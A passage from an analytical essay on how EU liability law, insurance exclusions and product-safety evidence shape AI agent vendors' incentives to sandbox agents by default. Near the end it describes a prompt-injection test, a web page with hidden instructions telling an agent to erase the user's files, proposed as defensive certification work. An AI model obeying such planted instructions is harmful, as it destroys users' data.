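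A low claim rate is realistic because suing costs money. Shavell gives an example in which an accident costs the victim 100 and a lawsuit would cost 200. A precaution costing 1 would cut the probability of the accident from certainty to 1 in 100. Nobody sues, so the injurer takes no precaution and society loses 100. If victims were certain to sue, the injurer would take the precaution, and the expected total cost, including the precaution and the occasional accident and lawsuit, would be only 4. People who lose family photos are in much the same position, because each claim is too small to pursue even though the threat of many claims would prevent losses greater than the cost of suing.

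The vendor's own legal costs make the incentive to sandbox somewhat stronger. The original €3,600 saving comes from avoiding 1.8 claims of €2,000 each. If each claim cost €5,000 to defend, avoiding them would save another €9,000.

Collective actions could raise the claim rate. Under the Representative Actions Directive, (EU) 2020/1828, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people. In Germany, the organisation must show that the case may affect the claims of at least 50 consumers. In the example, 100 people a year lose files without the sandbox. If one in five has a compensable loss, it would take two and a half years to reach 50, and those people might still have trouble finding each other. Collective actions are much better suited to the attack on 50,000 users.

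### Why vendors built sandboxes before the laws applied

Several vendors introduced sandboxes before either law's main rules applied, citing convenience and security. Anthropic announced sandboxing for Claude Code in October 2025, partly because frequent approval requests slowed developers down and made them less attentive. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

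OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex on Windows. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that users had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent unrestricted access. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* likewise describes adding a sandbox as a way to keep the existing level of security while interrupting users less. Zed gives much the same reasons for switching on the sandbox in its code editor for everyone from version 1.14.

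None of these accounts mentions liability, but this is weak evidence about motive, since companies rarely publicize their legal worries and the texts of both EU laws had been public since November 2024. Still, vendors already had a commercial reason to offer a sandbox that lets people leave an agent running unattended, so little of the decision to offer one can be attributed to the laws.

Sandboxes also lose customers when they get in the way. At €20 a month, a customer brings in €240 a year, so losing 15 of a million customers would cancel the €3,600 saved in compensation. Wiesen describes how much work it took OpenAI to avoid annoying Windows users. One of Microsoft's existing isolation tools was too narrow for open-ended programming, and another was not available on home editions of Windows. OpenAI instead created separate user accounts and firewall rules, which require an administrator's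 permission at setup.

Anthropic's first design for Cowork ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. The company then moved the part that handles conversation with the user outside the machine, but kept running the agent's code inside it. A vendor with fewer engineers might have dropped the isolation altogether.

#### Reputation and business customers

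Bad publicity can cost a vendor far more than compensation. If news of one deleted photo collection leads 1,000 customers to cancel, the vendor loses €240,000 a year, more than all the harm the sandbox prevents in the example. But the risk of bad publicity only gives vendors a reason to sandbox if people hear about the damage and blame the vendor. Users who think they caused the damage by clicking the wrong thing probably won't complain publicly.

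Businesses have more reason than consumers to insist on containment before they buy, because the directive does not cover their losses and vendors' contracts often cap what they can recover. They also have staff who can check the settings. A large customer could demand the controls that OpenAI applies to its own employees, who must run Codex either in read-only mode or with write access limited to the workspace.

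Some business customers object to isolation, though. Anthropic reports that security teams asked why their software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. The company now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. A bank with strict monitoring rules could reasonably prefer a less isolated agent that it can watch live.

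### Insurance and AI exclusions

Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to sandbox, depending on what the insurer knows. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) compares insurers that have information about their customers' behaviour with those that do not. A vendor whose premium stays the same whatever its settings has less reason to pay for a sandbox than an uninsured vendor, since the insurer bears the loss. If the insurer checks whether the agent is sandboxed by default and sets the premium accordingly, a vendor that sandboxes pays a lower premium every year.

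The reward may still be small, because an insurer has little reason to offer a discount larger than the claims it expects to avoid. In the original calculation, those claims total €3,600 across a million users. An insurer would encourage sandboxing much more by refusing to cover uncontained agents at all, particularly if business customers require proof of insurance.

In the United States, insurers are moving towards excluding AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, produced optional generative AI exclusions dated January 2026. According to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, one form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The form's definition of generative AI includes models that create text or code, so it could well apply to an agent whose command burst a family's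 pipe. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use such forms.

These exclusions may spread to Europe. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, an Australian trade report, notes that most insurers worldwide draw on Verisk's expertise in policy wording. European insurers may not adopt the same terms, so a vendor would need to check its own policy.

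Many insurance policies do not mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this omission could lead to disputes under cyber, professional and third-party cover. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, says a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and calls for a more nuanced approach.

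An insurance exclusion makes a wealthy vendor more careful because it has to pay any compensation itself. If the vendor has little money, the exclusion may leave victims unpaid. Specialised cover could help if insurers inspect the agents. In November 2026, the insurer Cowbell announced a standalone policy for American businesses that deploy AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Such a policy would encourage users to choose a contained agent if the premium depended on the agent's permissions.

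### How the rules could misfire

A vendor may find it cheaper to collect evidence against its users than to contain its agent. The vendor in the example expects to pay €4,000 a year in compensation without the sandbox and €400 with it. If courts halved every award because of approval prompts, these amounts would fall to €2,000 and €200. The sandbox would then save the vendor €1,800 a year instead of €3,600, although it would prevent just as much harm.

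Warnings can have the same effect. OpenAI tells Codex users that full access mode might cause destructive actions and data loss. The warning is accurate and useful, but it would also help the company argue that a user had accepted the risk. Courts can limit this argument by giving little weight to approvals that users could not understand.

Another risk is that vendors move agents to their own servers to avoid the Cyber Resilience Act. Claimants would then lose the presumption of defect based on a breach of the Act, and vendors would generally avoid fines under it. The move could improve or reduce safety. Anthropic's chat product claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on the company's servers with no access to the user's files, which protects a laptop better than many local sandboxes. But a cloud agent that holds the user's passwords can still delete an online photo archive.

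Distributing non-commercial software for free can leave its victims with no one to claim compensation from. It also weakens the price effect in Shavell's model, because a dangerous free agent costs users no more than a safe one, so they have no financial reason to use it less.

Liability also has little effect on a vendor that could not pay the damages. Suppose a start-up with €50,000 in assets faces the attack in the table, which wipes 50,000 users' files and causes €20 million of compensable harm. If victims claim half of that, the company would owe €10 million, but its owners can lose only the €50,000 in the company. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, their expected yearly loss is €500 instead of €100,000. Economists call such injurers judgment-proof. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance.

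In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell lists inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit among the factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Both favour regulation here. An authority can order a start-up to switch on its sandbox before anyone loses a file, without waiting for 50 victims. But vendors know more about their agents than authorities do, which favours liability.

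### Studies of liability and product safety

Most of the evidence on whether liability makes products safer comes from physical goods in the United States. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell reviewed the main statistical studies they knew of, which covered small aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines, and found no measurable safety benefit from liability in these three industries.

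The aircraft studies examined the effects of a sharp rise in liability. Manufacturers spent $24 million defending and paying claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Robert Martin found that fatal accidents became rarer both from 1950 to 1969, before strict liability, and from 1970 to 1989, but that the decline was slower in the second period. Randy Nelson and James Drews later found that strict liability had increased accidents, because the high price of new planes led people to keep flying older, more dangerous ones.

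John Graham used regression analysis to look for an effect of liability on American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found essentially none. He also studied five safety problems in vehicles, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. Liability was not necessary for the improvement in any of them, because manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to fears for their reputation. Graham found that lawsuits could speed up changes, though, partly through publicity.

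Richard Manning's vaccine study found that suits against makers of a combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 in 1985–87, while the vaccine stayed essentially the same. That may be only because manufacturers had no safer version ready to sell, whereas a vendor with a finished sandbox does.

Studies of safety regulation found better results, at least for cars. Lloyd Orr analysed fatal accidents from 1975 to 1978 and concluded that new rules had saved as many as 9,200 lives. Other regulation seems to have done much less. Kip Viscusi thought the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's rules probably had little impact.

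None of these studies isolates the effect of liability, because other things changed at the same time. Overall accident rates can also hide a small drop in accidents caused by defective products. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, strongly criticised the sceptical conclusion, and Polinsky and Shavell (2010) defended it in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

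The results apply only partly to agents. Aircraft buyers have an obvious reason to study safety records, and officials must certify a plane's design before it goes on sale. Most agents face no outside check before launch, and families know little about their settings, so liability has more room to improve agents than it had to improve planes. But the American lawsuits concerned deaths and injuries, which people have far more reason to sue over than a folder of photos. Liability had no visible effect there, even though the claims were much larger than most agent users will ever have.

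Software is also unusually cheap to correct. A carmaker has to recall vehicles, whereas a software vendor can change a default for everyone with one update. If the sandbox already exists, as it does in Marta's case, a modest legal threat might be enough to make the vendor turn it on by default. Nobody can test this yet, because there is no reliable count of deletions by agents before and after a change in the law.

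### The incentive for vendors, integrators and users

Vendors have a modest legal reason to turn the sandbox on by default. It is strongest for desktop agents sold to families from December 2027, when breaching the Act can lead to fines and help claimants prove a defect. It is also substantial for agents that control physical devices. For coding tools sold to professionals, most losses fall outside the directive, so customers' demands will probably matter more than the law. Building a sandbox also costs a vendor much more than changing a setting on an existing one.

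**Integrators** should worry more about a rare disaster than about ordinary mistakes. With 10,000 users and the starting figures above, a small integrator would save only €36 a year in compensation. But an integrator in the EU is the easiest company for victims to sue, and it may be unable to recover the money from a foreign or bankrupt vendor. It therefore has a good reason to limit access with narrow credentials, which are usually cheap and under its control, and to choose a vendor whose sandbox is on by default.

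**Users** bear most of the damage but have little reason to tolerate inconvenience. The sandbox in the example saves each user an average of 18 cents a year, so someone who values their time at €20 an hour would do better to switch it off if it wasted more than about half a minute a year. Backups make more sense because they also protect against theft and broken disks. A business that could lose €80,000 in orders, or someone with a single copy of irreplaceable photos, has more reason to keep the sandbox on.

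### Proposals to strengthen the incentive

One proposal is to presume that an agent is defective if it ships without isolation. The vendor would then have to show that the agent was safe in some other way. This would help claimants who cannot afford an expert, but a missing sandbox is already one of the easier defects to prove. The main obstacle for people with small losses is the cost of suing. If the presumption doubled the claim rate in the example, a vendor with a sandbox would save only another €3,600 a year.

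The presumption would also be too broad for an email agent that can only write drafts. A vendor could satisfy a badly worded rule with a sandbox that still gave access to the whole disk. Because Article 3 of the directive bars stricter national rules, the presumption would need an EU amendment, and the Commission's first review of the directive is not due until December 2030. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* raises the wider concern that liability may discourage useful new products if courts are biased against unfamiliar risks. A presumption limited to consumer agents that can permanently delete files would answer most of these objections, but not the cost of suing.

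A fixed payment for permanently lost private data would address that cost more directly. Airlines already owe passengers €250 to €600 for many cancelled flights, without requiring proof of loss. If half of the 90 victims in the example could claim €300 each, the sandbox would save the vendor €13,500. People might invent losses or delete their own files and blame the agent, but tamper-resistant logs would make this harder. The payment should probably not apply to files that the user can restore for free.

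Compulsory insurance would help victims when the vendor cannot pay. It would encourage containment only if insurers inspected the agents, and it could shut out small companies if insurers refused to cover AI. A requirement limited to agents that control physical devices would be easier to defend, since injuries are more serious than other kinds of damage and more familiar to insurers.

The most promising change is to name isolation in a harmonised standard under the Cyber Resilience Act. Authorities could then check agents before anyone suffered harm, and courts would have a benchmark for what people can expect. The general standard on product properties is not due until October 2027, so there may be time to include isolation.

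The standard could set a required result and list isolation as one accepted way to achieve it. This would address the usual objection to naming one technique, which is that it could lock in a design that attackers later defeat, or exclude a better one. The Act's technology-neutral wording reflects the same concern. Testers might give an agent a web page with hidden instructions to erase the user's files, then check whether every file outside the task survives or can be recovered. A vendor could pass by using a sandbox, a working copy or a recycle bin that the agent cannot empty.

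Standards are voluntary, and this one would not apply to most cloud agents. It might also leave out the agent's own mistakes, because it is unclear whether the Act covers them. But the protections it calls for would often limit the damage from those mistakes too.
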